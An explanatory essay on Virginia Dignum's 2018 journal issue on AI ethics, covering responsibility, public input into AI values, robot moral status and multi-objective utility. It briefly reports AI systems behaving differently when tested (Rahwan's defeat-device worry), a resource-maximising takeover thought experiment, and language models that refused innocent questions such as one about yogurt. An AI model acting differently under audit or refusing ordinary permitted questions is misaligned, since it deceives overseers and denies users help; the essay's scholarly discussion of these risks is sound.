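# Virginia Dignum's 2018 special issue on ethics in artificial intelligence

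## The editorial and its three levels of ethics

The ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) deals with how AI systems ought to behave, who is responsible for what they do, and what their makers owe to the people those systems affect. The journal *Ethics and Information Technology* devoted its March 2018 issue (volume 20, number 1) to the subject. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum edited the issue and wrote a three-page editorial that divides the field into ethics by design, ethics in design and ethics for design. Five papers follow. According to the volume's entry in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, they are by Iyad Rahwan; Joanna Bryson; Peter Vamplew and four colleagues; Vincent Bonnemains, Claire Saurel and Catherine Tessier; and Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz.

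Dignum worked at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands at the time, and became a professor at Umeå University in Sweden that October. In September 2018, she told an audience that the word "ethics" had never come up in her 30 years in the field until recently. She now saw a new set of AI principles every day, according to NEXT Conference's *Virginia Dignum* (2018), a live blog of the event.

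Her editorial names three organised efforts of this kind. More than 20 researchers and other experts on technology formed the Foundation for Responsible Robotics in December 2015, according to Parkin's *Robot revolution raises urgent societal issues not yet addressed by policy* (2015). Its president, Aimee van Wynsberghe, said that robots are "only as responsible as the humans who build and use them". The engineers' association IEEE launched an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in April 2016, published the first version of its guidance, *Ethically Aligned Design*, that December, and later approved eleven projects for technical standards. The third effort is the Partnership on AI, which Suleyman's *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016) presented as a non-profit forum that DeepMind, Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft had set up to work out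 best practices. Umeå University's *New professor with focus on ethical and societal impact of AI* (2018) lists Dignum on the executive committee of the IEEE initiative and on the scientific board of the robotics foundation.

### Artefacts and responsibility

Dignum begins by observing that people used to see robots, chatbots and similar systems as tools, but were coming to see them as autonomous agents and teammates. This change raises questions that she lists without answering: what it means for such a system to make a decision, whether anyone can hold it accountable, how people can control it once learning has changed it far beyond its initial setup, and whether society should allow this sort of autonomy in commercial products at all. She dismisses the dystopias of film and fiction, writing that AI already changes daily life mostly for the better, in health, safety and productivity. But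 she says a good outcome depends on introducing these systems in ways that build trust and respect human and civil rights.

The editorial's central premise is that AI systems, whatever their autonomy or ability to learn, are artefacts that people construct to fulfil some goal. On this view, a company cannot escape responsibility by saying that the machine made the decision. But Dignum thinks that as machines make more decisions themselves, the need to rethink responsibility becomes perhaps the most important issue.

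The editorial explains this only briefly. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2017), published the previous September, is more concrete. It asks who is to blame when a self-driving car harms a pedestrian. It could be the builder of the sensors, the builder of the software that picks the path, the authorities that allowed the car on the road, the owner who adjusted its settings, or the car itself, because its behaviour comes from its own learning. Human decisions are involved in every case, including the last, and no single person made the decisive one.

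Dignum calls for methods that bring societal, legal and moral values into AI at every stage, from analysis and design to deployment and evaluation. Some of these methods concern how machines themselves reason about ethical matters, but she gives more weight to frameworks that guide design choices, limit the reach of AI systems, ensure that data is handled properly and help individuals decide how involved to be.

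Values pose their own difficulty because they depend on culture and often stay implicit. Suppose a hospital wants software to rank the patients who arrive in its emergency department. The nurses who now do this may move a frightened child forward without ever having stated a rule about children. Managers may care most about waiting times, and patients about feeling that nobody jumped the queue. Dignum proposes eliciting the values of all stakeholders and making them explicit, which she expects to improve understanding and trust.

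Dignum says that people need methods to bring values into the open. She then writes "That is" and lists what AI reasoning should be able to do: take values into account, weigh the priorities of different stakeholders in different cultures, explain itself and guarantee transparency. She presents the list as a restatement of the first demand, but the two are separate. A hospital could hold long consultations, settle on its priorities and write them into a fixed scoring rule that requires no moral reasoning by the software. Whether machines should do the weighing themselves is a further question, and much of the special issue concerns it.

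Dignum calls the programme as a whole responsible AI, and defines it as human responsibility for developing intelligent systems in line with fundamental human principles and values. She writes that it is more than ticking ethical boxes in a report or adding features and switch-off buttons. Most of that sentence comes from the September 2017 article, but the switch-off buttons are new, and she may well have had the issue's last paper in mind, in which Arnold and Scheutz argue that an emergency button comes too late. She also dropped her bolder 2017 claim that "no system can be truly intelligent if it cannot understand responsibility". In the editorial, she describes responsibility as fundamental to autonomy and as a core stance for AI research, which leaves open whether a machine has to understand it.

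### By design, in design and for design

Ethics by design, the editorial's first level, is "the technical/algorithmic integration of ethical reasoning capabilities" into the behaviour of an autonomous system. Suppose a woman of 30 with heavy bleeding and a man of 80 with a failing heart both need the only free resuscitation bay. Surgeons can very probably save the woman, while the man has waited longer and has poorer chances. A triage system with ethics by design would represent the factors relevant to the choice, perhaps expected benefit, urgency and a rule against counting age for its own sake, and use them to rank the patients. The system need not make the final decision. Dignum includes systems that alert users or monitors to a possible departure from ethical principles, so a program that only warned a nurse that her ranking seemed to break the rule on age would also qualify.

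Ethics in design means the "regulatory and engineering methods" by which people analyse and evaluate the ethical implications of AI systems as these "integrate or replace traditional social structures". If a hospital used software to rank patients for triage, assessors would study how the hospital works with the software in use. They would compare waiting times before and after the change, and check whether patients who speak the local language badly are ranked lower than others with the same complaint. They would also check whether nurses still overrule the software after six months or have stopped reviewing its rankings. A triage nurse can listen to a worried parent and has a superior to answer to, so somebody has to establish who listens and who is accountable once a program produces the list.

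Ethics for design concerns the integrity of the people who develop and use AI, which "codes of conduct, standards and certification processes" are meant to secure. A professional code might bar the triage vendor's engineers from withholding known error rates from the hospital, and a certification body might refuse to license the product until an outside auditor had examined it. Dignum's definition also covers those who employ and manage AI systems, so it would include a rule about which of the hospital's doctors may alter the weights in the ranking.

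The three levels can occur separately. Software that only predicts each patient's risk of death does no ethical reasoning, but people still have to assess its effects and hold its developers to rules. A system could also reason flawlessly from a principle that nobody at the hospital had agreed to.

Ethics in design and ethics for design are harder to keep separate, as the IEEE initiative's standards projects show. P7003, on algorithmic bias, sets out steps for removing bias from code and criteria for choosing validation data. It is ethics in design because it describes a procedure, but it is also ethics for design because developers undertake to follow it as a standard. Another project, P7001, deals with systems that can assess their own actions and help users understand the systems' decisions, so it also comes close to ethics by design.

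Dignum is inconsistent in naming this level. Her list calls it "Ethics for Design", but the next paragraph, where she sorts the papers, calls it "Ethics for Designers", without comment. Her Umeå lecture slides, titled *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, use "Ethics for Design(ers)". "Designers" suits the definition better, because integrity belongs to people, though it leaves out the users whom the definition also covers. The editorial puts regulatory methods under ethics in design, while the slides list regulation first under ethics for design(ers), ahead of certification, standards and conduct. Dignum's work therefore supports placing a law on AI under either heading.

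### The debt to "Responsible Autonomy"

Dignum cites her own conference paper, *Responsible Autonomy*, in the editorial's call to rethink responsibility. The paper appeared in August 2017 in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Delft Design for Values (2017), a university institute, announced it as the work of its executive director, and the paper reflects the institute's outlook throughout. Design for values, also known as value-sensitive design, assumes that no design is free of values, so designers do better to state theirs. They translate a value into norms, and the norms into requirements that an engineer can build. In the hospital, equal treatment might lead to the norm that language should not affect waiting time, and then to a requirement that the system call an interpreter before it assigns a score. An auditor can trace these steps backwards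 to see why the requirement exists.

The main contribution of *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) is a set of four ways to handle moral decisions that involve machines. The first is human control, which ranges from an autopilot under human supervision to a "guardian angel" that supervises the human. In the second, which Dignum calls regulation, engineers build the constraints into the surroundings so that the machine never faces a moral dilemma, as in a smart highway whose infrastructure controls the cars. The third is an artificial moral agent, which evaluates the moral consequences of its options and explains its behaviour in moral terms. The fourth is to have the machine pick at random, if there is something wrong with deliberately choosing between two wrongs.

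Dignum then asks who is accountable and who is responsible under each option. She uses accountability to mean answering for a decision, and responsibility to mean being in charge of it or causing it. Under human control, the user is both accountable and responsible, and under regulation, institutions are. With a random choice, neither is possible. The paper is not quite consistent about artificial moral agents. In one passage, Dignum treats the machine as responsible but not accountable, since it caused the decision but may be unable to answer for it. In her comparison of the options, she treats it as accountable too, because of its explanations.

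The right decision depends on the ethical theory a machine follows. Dignum illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. A utilitarian machine would save the greater number, while a machine built on human rights would not pull the lever, because it is not for the machine to decide over the lives of others. A theory also needs values. Applying "the best for the most" requires someone to say whether "the best" means health, wealth or something else, and cultures rank such values differently. Dignum suggests that a self-driving car that puts pleasure first will tend to protect its passenger, while one that puts benevolence first may protect pedestrians. She recalls the Roman emperor who let the crowd at the circus decide, and is wary of settling the ranking by popular vote because people may accept something that is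 morally unacceptable.

The editorial takes its sentence about rethinking responsibility almost unchanged from the conclusion of Dignum's 2017 paper, along with the list of things AI reasoning should be able to do. It omits the paper's four options and survey of ethical theories. It adds subjects that Dignum had expressly set aside in 2017: regulation in the legal sense, codes of conduct, and the rights of AI and robots, which Bryson's paper discusses in the special issue.

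The September 2017 article stands between the two. In it, Dignum rested responsible AI on three pillars: society's readiness to take responsibility, through training, codes of conduct and legislation; mechanisms that let AI systems reason about human values; and participation by people across cultures. In the editorial, the reasoning mechanisms became ethics by design, while codes and legislation, which had shared a pillar, went to different levels. Participation appears in the call to elicit stakeholders' values, though it could easily have been a fourth level.

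### Where the five papers fall

Dignum assigns the papers by Rahwan and Bryson mostly to ethics in design and partly to ethics for designers. She presents the other three, by Vamplew, Bonnemains, Arnold and their co-authors, as different approaches to ethics by design. She doesn't explain why the first two papers belong to both categories, but the papers suggest some reasons. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) mainly discusses how a whole society can set and check the values of algorithms with broad effects, and he adds that this requires industry standards as well as government regulation. Bryson concludes that people should not build AI to which they would owe moral duties, which is an obligation on builders.

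None of the five papers is mainly about codes of conduct, standards or certification. Ethics for design is only a secondary aspect of two papers, although the IEEE initiative was most active at that level and Dignum sat on the initiative's committee. Dignum also wrote in the editorial that frameworks for people's choices matter most, but three of the five papers are about what happens inside the machine.

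She says those three papers assume that designers already have a clear, consistent and shared set of ethical principles. This is a lot to assume, since earlier in the editorial she describes values as culturally variable and often unspoken. Rahwan addresses this problem directly by asking how a society could negotiate such principles. She also somewhat overstates what the three papers assume. Vamplew and his colleagues start from objectives that may conflict, and Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier apply three ethical frameworks to a single dilemma, so neither group needs its principles to agree with one another.

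## Two papers on society's part: Rahwan and Bryson

Rahwan, who was at the MIT Media Lab when he wrote his paper, doubts that one expert can set the values of a system that affects a whole society. He starts from human-in-the-loop control, which engineers have studied for decades and in which a person programs the software that runs a process, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. A pilot who supervises an autopilot is in the loop. Anyone who marks an email as spam is also in the loop, in a weaker sense, because the filter learns from the correction.

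Rahwan gives this person two functions. The first is to catch errors. For example, a credit-scoring program may reject an adult because somebody mistyped her age, and a clerk who sees her photograph can correct the error. The second is to be accountable for damage. A person who expects to bear the consequences has a reason to prevent mistakes, and nobody has found a way to punish an algorithm. The accountable person may be a drone operator who acts within seconds or a programmer who works on a car for years.

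This works well when everyone wants the same thing from the system, as when the passengers, the airline and the people under the flight path all want the plane to land safely. Rahwan is concerned with software that steers millions of cars, filters the news for millions of voters or allocates work across an economy. People disagree about what such software should aim at, and whoever runs it has interests too. An operator can correct a malfunction but has no authority to decide whose interests should come second.

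Rahwan calls his alternative society-in-the-loop and sums it up as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where HITL stands for human-in-the-loop. Social contract theory, which he traces from Thomas Hobbes in 1651 to John Rawls in the twentieth century, holds that a government's power is legitimate because the governed consent to it. People accept a ruler who enforces agreements between strangers because this lets them cooperate. Later thinkers added that the ruler must carry out the general will and answer for violations of rights. Society-in-the-loop therefore keeps human supervision and correction, and adds an agreement among the people affected about what the supervisors should check for. It also works more slowly, more like public feedback on legislation than a pilot flying a plane.

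Rahwan's analogy with the social contract is weakest on enforcement. Citizens don't follow the details of government, as he notes, but they can replace the people in charge. He also regards some private algorithms as "effective sovereigns", but nobody can vote out the maker of a news filter. He relies partly on government regulation to fill this gap, so his algorithmic contract would depend on the ordinary political one.

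### What the contract has to settle

With driverless cars, society would first have to settle trade-offs between values. A speed limit of zero would prevent road accidents but also end driving, so regulators look for a balance that people accept and revise it as they learn. Society would also have to decide who benefits and who is put at risk. A car that swerves onto the pavement to avoid a lorry protects its passengers but endangers pedestrians.

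The market is unlikely to settle this well. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, describe an earlier study by Rahwan's group in which 76% of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. But when asked what they would buy, participants rated a car that protected them and their families 50 out of 100, and one that would sacrifice them 19.

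Rahwan sees three gaps between this situation and a working contract. One is that lawyers and ethicists are skilled at spotting moral hazards but can't always state what they expect in a form that engineers can implement. He hopes that value-sensitive design, large online surveys and automated analysis of opinion on social media will help.

Another gap concerns externalities, the harms that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. A detail of a car's software may unintentionally move risk from passengers to pedestrians, and the car may shift the balance further as it learns. Even after someone measures the harm, the parties still have to negotiate over it. For this negotiation, Rahwan turns to computational social choice, which studies procedures for combining many people's preferences. He also cites the philosopher Derek Leben's proposal to program cars as people would if they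 did not know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian. Leben expects people in that position to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

The last gap is verification. Engineers cannot always describe their systems' behaviour in terms that an ethicist can check, and even fairness has several mathematical definitions. Rahwan thinks source code reveals little, because discrimination often comes from how code and data interact. He wants professional auditors to study the systems' behaviour instead. They might send a hiring program sample applications to see whether irrelevant details change the result, or run a car's software through simulated traffic to see whom it puts at risk.

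He also explains how an audit could fail. Some vehicles have carried "defeat devices", which let them pass emissions tests and then pollute on the road. A driverless car might likewise detect that its test contains unusually many moral dilemmas, and behave differently than it would in traffic. Auditors would therefore have to keep monitoring the cars after certification, perhaps with the help of other programs.

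Rahwan accepts the journalist Walter Lippmann's argument from the 1920s that the public's role is limited because nobody can be well informed on every policy question. Even a medical expert has no special competence in monetary policy. Lippmann wanted the public to act as a check on power, relying on experts and journalists who disagree with one another to explain the issues clearly. Rahwan sees much merit in this but thinks Lippmann overlooked the public's part in shaping moral values. For example, experts can tell people that recycling protects the environment, but they cannot dictate how much the environment should matter.

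### The Moral Machine survey

Rahwan himself tried to collect the public's values through the Moral Machine, a website that he and his colleagues opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), published seven months after the special issue, reported 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Visitors saw a driverless car that could not avoid killing someone, and chose which of two groups should die. Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was random, and the other 12 tested six characteristics twice each: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The software also varied whether the car would have to swerve, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate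 how much each one changed a character's chance of survival.

The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. When the researchers grouped 130 countries by their answers, they found a western, an eastern and a southern cluster. The preference for the young was weakest in the eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and strongest in the southern one, which consists of Latin America and some countries with French influence. Respondents from countries with greater economic inequality distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low status.

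Awad and colleagues did not ask governments to copy these preferences. They warned only that policymakers who rule out distinctions by age, as a German ethics commission had done in 2017, must expect a backlash when a car sacrifices children. They also acknowledged that the respondents had selected themselves and did not represent their countries.

The main criticism of the survey's method is that it gave people no way to ask for equal treatment. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put similar choices to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, but offered about half of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those with the third option chose equal treatment.

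In their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 visitors, who could move a slider for each feature or leave it in the middle to show that the feature should not count. These visitors most often chose the middle for gender and fitness. They also chose it for social status, although they had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. They still preferred to save younger people.

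The two groups of researchers largely agree that people want equal treatment regardless of gender, fitness and status when given that option. They disagree about age, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. The sliders are imperfect evidence against this figure, because each started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the final answer. A regulator asking whether cars should favour children could get either answer by changing the form of the question. This is a problem for Rahwan's first remedy, because a survey can partly create the values it is supposed to record.

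In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the philosopher John Harris rejected the project altogether and accused the researchers of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about the nature of morality and the law. Savulescu and colleagues take a middle position. They agree that some preferences should have no influence, however popular, and point out that the researchers never asked whether people would rather save members of their own ethnic group. But ethicists disagree too and are also swayed by how a question is framed, so leaving the matter to them would risk "the tyranny of the unusual few". Savulescu and colleagues would use survey results as one input to a deliberation that tests those results against ethical principles, and would give the results more weight where reasonable people disagree. This is close to Rahwan's answer to Lippmann, though it gives experts a larger role.

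### Public input into AI models

The same questions have since come up for general-purpose AI models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) described an attempt to compare public views with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

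People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most often about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The input thus went into the models' rules and not directly into their training.

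The 80% figure only measures agreement with one model's reading of the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced its reading. The company also selected the prompts and did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. In Rahwan's terms, OpenAI worked on articulating values but left out the contract, because participants had no power over the result.

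An earlier experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), went further on the technical side by training a language model on principles that came from the public. The model showed less bias than a comparison model on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. This suggests that public input need not make a model less capable, but it leaves open who should make the final decision on the principles.

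Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, address that question for models that a country develops for its own citizens, with Denmark as their example. They want citizens to help write and revise a model's principles, and a deliberative body to mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision would give the majority's and minority's wording equal standing, so that later revisers could see who had lost the argument and why. The Moral Machine's averages don't preserve this record. So far the evidence for the scheme comes from a simulation. The scheme remained stable with half of the citizens acting in bad faith, provided that 75% of the seats on the deliberative body went to people with good intentions, but real citizens may be harder to divide into these two groups.

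### Bryson's case against moral status for AI

Rahwan assumes that the parties to the contract are people, with machines in between. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, argues that people should keep it that way. She defines a moral agent as something a society holds responsible for its actions, and a moral patient as something whose well-being a society holds itself responsible for preserving. She includes neither intelligence nor consciousness in these definitions. A healthy adult is normally both an agent and a patient, while a baby is only a patient.

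Bryson had already made the argument of *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* in a shorter conference paper (2016). The version in the special issue adds a section of definitions. The most radical defines ethics as the whole set of behaviours that maintains a society. Under this definition, people have to compare societies by a named standard, such as equality, rather than simply call one more ethical than another.

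Bryson concludes that ethical systems, like AI systems, are human artefacts. Societies already protect objects when they choose to, as Muslims do with copies of the Koran and Americans with their flag. So a society could make a robot a moral patient or a moral agent, but no fact about the robot would force it to. People decide both what kind of machine to build and what status to give it. Bryson thinks they should make these choices coherently and disrupt existing norms as little as possible.

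She then considers what would happen if people treated machines as responsible. A machine can recognise and choose the socially approved option, but, like a well-trained dog, it still isn't the one to hold responsible. If a dog or a car kills a child, the person who should have controlled it is legally responsible. Makers control when and how they create a robot, so Bryson thinks they would be disowning their own design if they shifted responsibility onto it. Politicians could blame a robot for needless deaths in war. A company could set up an underfunded, purely artificial entity to carry its legal liabilities, and bankrupting or imprisoning that entity would deter nobody.

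Bryson asks why anyone should build a machine that competes with people for resources, longs for status or fears injury and humiliation. Social animals evolved such feelings, but engineers can leave them out of a machine, and can keep backups so that it need not be mortal. She believes people can remain agnostic about whether machines have felt experience, because they can avoid building in motivations that involve suffering. She concludes that "we are therefore obliged not to build AI we are obliged to", meaning AI with moral claims on people.

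The argument about responsibility is strong, but it mostly concerns moral agents. Making something a moral patient need not remove anyone's responsibility. A dog's owner must not torture the dog and is still liable if it bites, and a law could treat a robot's owner the same way. Bryson does warn that if robots were moral patients, people might spend on them what their children or parents need. This is a reason for caution, though a much weaker one than the danger of companies escaping the law.

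Bryson's case against creating moral patients therefore depends more on her claim about suffering, which fits awkwardly with her definitions. If a moral patient is only what a society decides to protect, a machine that suffers would not be one until a society decided to protect it. Yet she says it would be wrong to make artefacts suffer, and calls potential AI subjects "second-order" moral patients for this reason. She could reply that existing societies already condemn cruelty and that coherence requires them to extend the principle to machines. But then the machine's capacity to suffer would limit the choice that she says is open.

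The practical premise is also uncertain. Bryson writes that no existing AI system suffers, while claiming to be agnostic about whether machines have experiences at all. She thinks the basic principles of machine learning are understood well enough to keep makers responsible even when nobody can interpret every part of a trained system. Her point is convincing for responsibility, since a company can be liable for a product it doesn't fully understand, but less convincing for suffering, since an engineer can know what a training process rewards without knowing whether the resulting system feels anything.

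### Robot rights and AI welfare

The philosopher David Gunkel, who had introduced a journal issue on machine morality with Bryson in 2014, wants to keep the question of robot rights open. He separates whether robots can have rights from whether they should, and places Bryson among those who think they can but should not. Gunkel distrusts the usual method of granting rights to whatever has a qualifying property such as consciousness. People disagree about what these properties are and cannot observe them directly in others, and those in power have often used such tests to exclude other people. He suggests that moral status arises from the way people encounter and respond to others, so nobody can settle the matter in advance by listing what a robot lacks.

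Gunkel and Bryson agree that moral status is partly a social construction, but they disagree over whether people's responses to robots deserve any authority. Bryson distrusts these responses because people also become attached to plush toys, and companies that sell robots can exploit the attachment. She takes more seriously an argument dating back to Kant that cruelty towards humanlike things may make people crueller to one another. Her remedy is to make the machine's nature plain. She cites the British Principles of Robotics, under which robots' appearance should not deceive people and their workings should be transparent. This would help with a toy that imitates pain, but it assumes the makers know that the machine feels none.

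Some people challenge Bryson more directly because they think AI welfare might matter whatever designers intend. The philosopher Jeff Sebo argued in 2025 that beings deserve some moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that they matter, and that this could soon include AI systems. On this view, a designer's purpose cannot determine whether a system matters, because the system might have experiences that nobody meant to give it. In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution for the models' welfare. The company had reported a pattern of apparent distress in tests. This is weak evidence of suffering, because a model that has learned from human writing could produce signs of distress without feeling any. Anthropic said it remained highly uncertain about the models' moral status.

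Bryson gives a partial answer. She considers whether useful intelligence might require pain and social striving, and says there is no evidence that it does. If someone showed that it did, she would have people stop, consult and develop laws on how much moral status to permit given the benefits. Sebo argues for acting earlier, while the evidence is still unclear. That argument could even support Bryson's prohibition, since a serious chance of creating something that suffers is a reason not to create it. But her rule applies before a system exists, and she offers much less guidance on what people would owe one that already existed.

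## Three papers on ethics inside the machine

Rahwan and Bryson write mainly about what people should decide, while the other three papers are about how a machine could act on such decisions. Peter Vamplew of Federation University Australia and four colleagues cover the most basic part of this, the rule a machine uses to decide what to do when its objectives conflict.

### Vamplew's care robot

The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number. For each action, the machine multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, and it takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a robot can remind a patient to take a tablet or stay silent. Taking the tablet is worth 10 points, and interrupting the patient subtracts 3. If a reminder raises the chance that the patient takes the tablet from 40% to 80%, speaking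 is worth 8 minus 3, or 5, and silence is worth 4, so the robot speaks. If the interruption subtracts 5 points instead, speaking is worth 3, and the robot stays silent.

In this calculation, respect for the patient is just another term in a sum. Designers can add any number of ethical constraints to a main goal in the same way, by scoring each one, multiplying the score by a weight and adding everything up. Vamplew and his colleagues accept that ethical, legal and safety requirements can be utility functions, but they object to merging them into one weighted total. They propose that the machine keep a separate score for each objective and choose by a rule that need not be a weighted sum.

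Their care robot has to balance a patient's compliance with treatment against the patient's autonomy. Suppose it has three options, with invented scores for each. It can insist until the patient gives in (action a1), which scores 1.0 for compliance and 0 for autonomy. It can mention the tablet once and leave (a2), which scores 0.5 and 1.0. Or it can compromise by reminding the patient twice and explaining the risks, which scores 0.7 and 0.5. The weights on compliance and autonomy add up to 1.

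| Weight on compliance | a1: insist (1.0, 0) | a2: mention once (0.5, 1.0) | Compromise (0.7, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The compromise never comes first, whatever the weight on compliance. If that weight is *w*, insisting scores *w*, mentioning the tablet once scores 1 − 0.5*w*, and the compromise scores 0.5 + 0.2*w*. Insisting beats the compromise when *w* is above 0.625, and a single mention beats it when *w* is below about 0.714, so at least one of them beats it at every weight. The compromise does win under a simple rule that requires at least 0.4 for autonomy and then maximises compliance. Insisting fails the autonomy requirement, and the compromise has more compliance than a single mention.

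A defender of weighted sums could reply that the robot should reject the compromise because choosing randomly between the two extremes gives better averages. If the robot insists with probability 0.45 and otherwise mentions the tablet once, it averages 0.725 for compliance and 0.55 for autonomy, both higher than the compromise's scores. On a graph, the compromise lies below the straight line between the two extremes, and maximizing a weighted sum never selects such a point. For a factory choosing between two production methods, the average might be all that matters. But this patient would have no autonomy 45% of the time, and more freedom on other days may not make up for that. So the threshold has to apply to each occasion. If it applied only to the average, the robot could insist 60% of the time and still average 0.4 for autonomy.

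The example therefore rules out linear weighting, but not other single-number utilities. A designer could give each action its compliance score if autonomy reaches 0.4, and −1 if it does not. The compromise would then score 0.7, a single mention 0.5 and insisting −1, while the random mixture would average −0.175. An ordinary maximiser of expected utility would choose the compromise. This works because the designer tests autonomy against a threshold before combining it with compliance into one number.

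### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

Three years after the special issue, Silver, Singh and colleagues defended the single number much more broadly in *Reward is enough* (2021). They work in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They suggested that maximising one reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, for example, would need to recognise dirty utensils, handle them, and encourage young children to make less mess. They also noted briefly that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of conflicting objectives, as well as an aversion to risk.

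Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that linear weights exclude some of the best available compromises, as in the care-robot case. They added that some preferences can't be expressed as a single number, such as a lexicographic ordering, which ranks options by one value and uses the next only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by first letter and then by second. This limit matters when the values vary continuously. It matters less when a machine has a fixed list of options, because a designer can number them from worst to best.

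Their argument about learning matters more in practice. Reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards step by step, but Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a non-linear utility function has to apply to the accumulated totals. If a patient should have a certain amount of autonomy over a week, no single reminder shows whether the robot has met the target. The designer could give the robot one reward at the end of the week, but such rare feedback would slow learning. Separate scores also help when priorities change. If fuel becomes expensive, a self-driving car that has learned about travel time, safety and fuel separately can switch to driving more economically at once, while a car trained on one fixed mixture of them has to learn again.

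The two groups disagree most about safety. Silver and his co-authors imagine a machine that earns a point for every round pebble it collects. To get more pebbles, it might study the tides, persuade people to help, quarry stone or build a company. They use the example to show how general intelligence could emerge from a simple goal, and suggest that many other rewards would produce similar abilities. Vamplew and colleagues see a resemblance to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips. If almost any reward can produce a capable machine, people can't tell from its capability whether they chose a good reward.

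The reply accepts much of the original hypothesis, including that a single reward may be enough for knowledge, learning and imitation. It also accepts that the difficulty of designing a good reward is no evidence against the hypothesis. It mainly argues that a single reward is a poor basis for machines that have to respect human values. Separate objectives would let a machine detect an unfamiliar conflict and stop. If a parrot got loose in an automated factory, for example, a system that had never had to weigh an animal's safety against production could call a human or shut down. This is a good reason to keep objectives separate, but the system could detect the conflict only if its designers had thought to include animal safety as an objective.

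Developers of language models now often train on several objectives, though many still combine them in a weighted sum. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained one model to follow weights written into the prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. Other models scored its answers for each quality, and training maximised the weighted sum of the scores. The method continually shifted training towards the weightings on which the model did worst.

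One test question asked which animals a person could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, bears and others. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. With equal weights, it gave a list and advised the person to check local laws and get a licence. So a weighted sum can produce a compromise. This is consistent with the care-robot argument, because a language model can choose from a huge number of answers, and adding a short warning probably makes an answer much more harmless and only slightly less helpful. Such an answer can lie above the line between the extremes, where a linear weighting can select it.

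The same experiments show a problem that no method of combining scores can solve. On one dataset, models with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The scoring model had rewarded these refusals, although a different scoring model penalised them. Keeping harmlessness as a separate objective didn't help, because its score measured the wrong thing.

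Adjustable weights also let a user set the weight on harmlessness to zero. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method closer to the care robot's threshold. It maximises one objective while keeping the others above minimum levels. Models with 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, achieved higher rewards with this method than with the alternatives tested. The minimum levels are also adjustable, so someone still has to decide how much harmlessness to require.

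### The drone dilemma

*Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) starts from ethical theories. The researchers, at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wanted a machine to judge its options and explain each judgement, perhaps to a human operator who shares control with it.

They describe a dilemma in terms of facts, decisions, consequences and judgements. A fact has one of two opposite values, such as humans safe or humans harmed. A decision is anything the machine can choose, including doing nothing. The decision leads to an event, and the consequence is a new set of values for the facts. A judgement classes the decision as acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined under each ethical theory. The model assumes that the machine knows all its options and their effects, and that all human lives have equal value.

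In their main example, a military drone has orders to destroy an automated launcher that threatens a strategic ammunition factory. Before the drone can do so, a missile heads for a supply shed near civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which would protect the civilians but destroy the drone, and the launcher could then attack the factory. Or the drone can continue its mission, which would save the factory and the drone but leave the civilians to be harmed.

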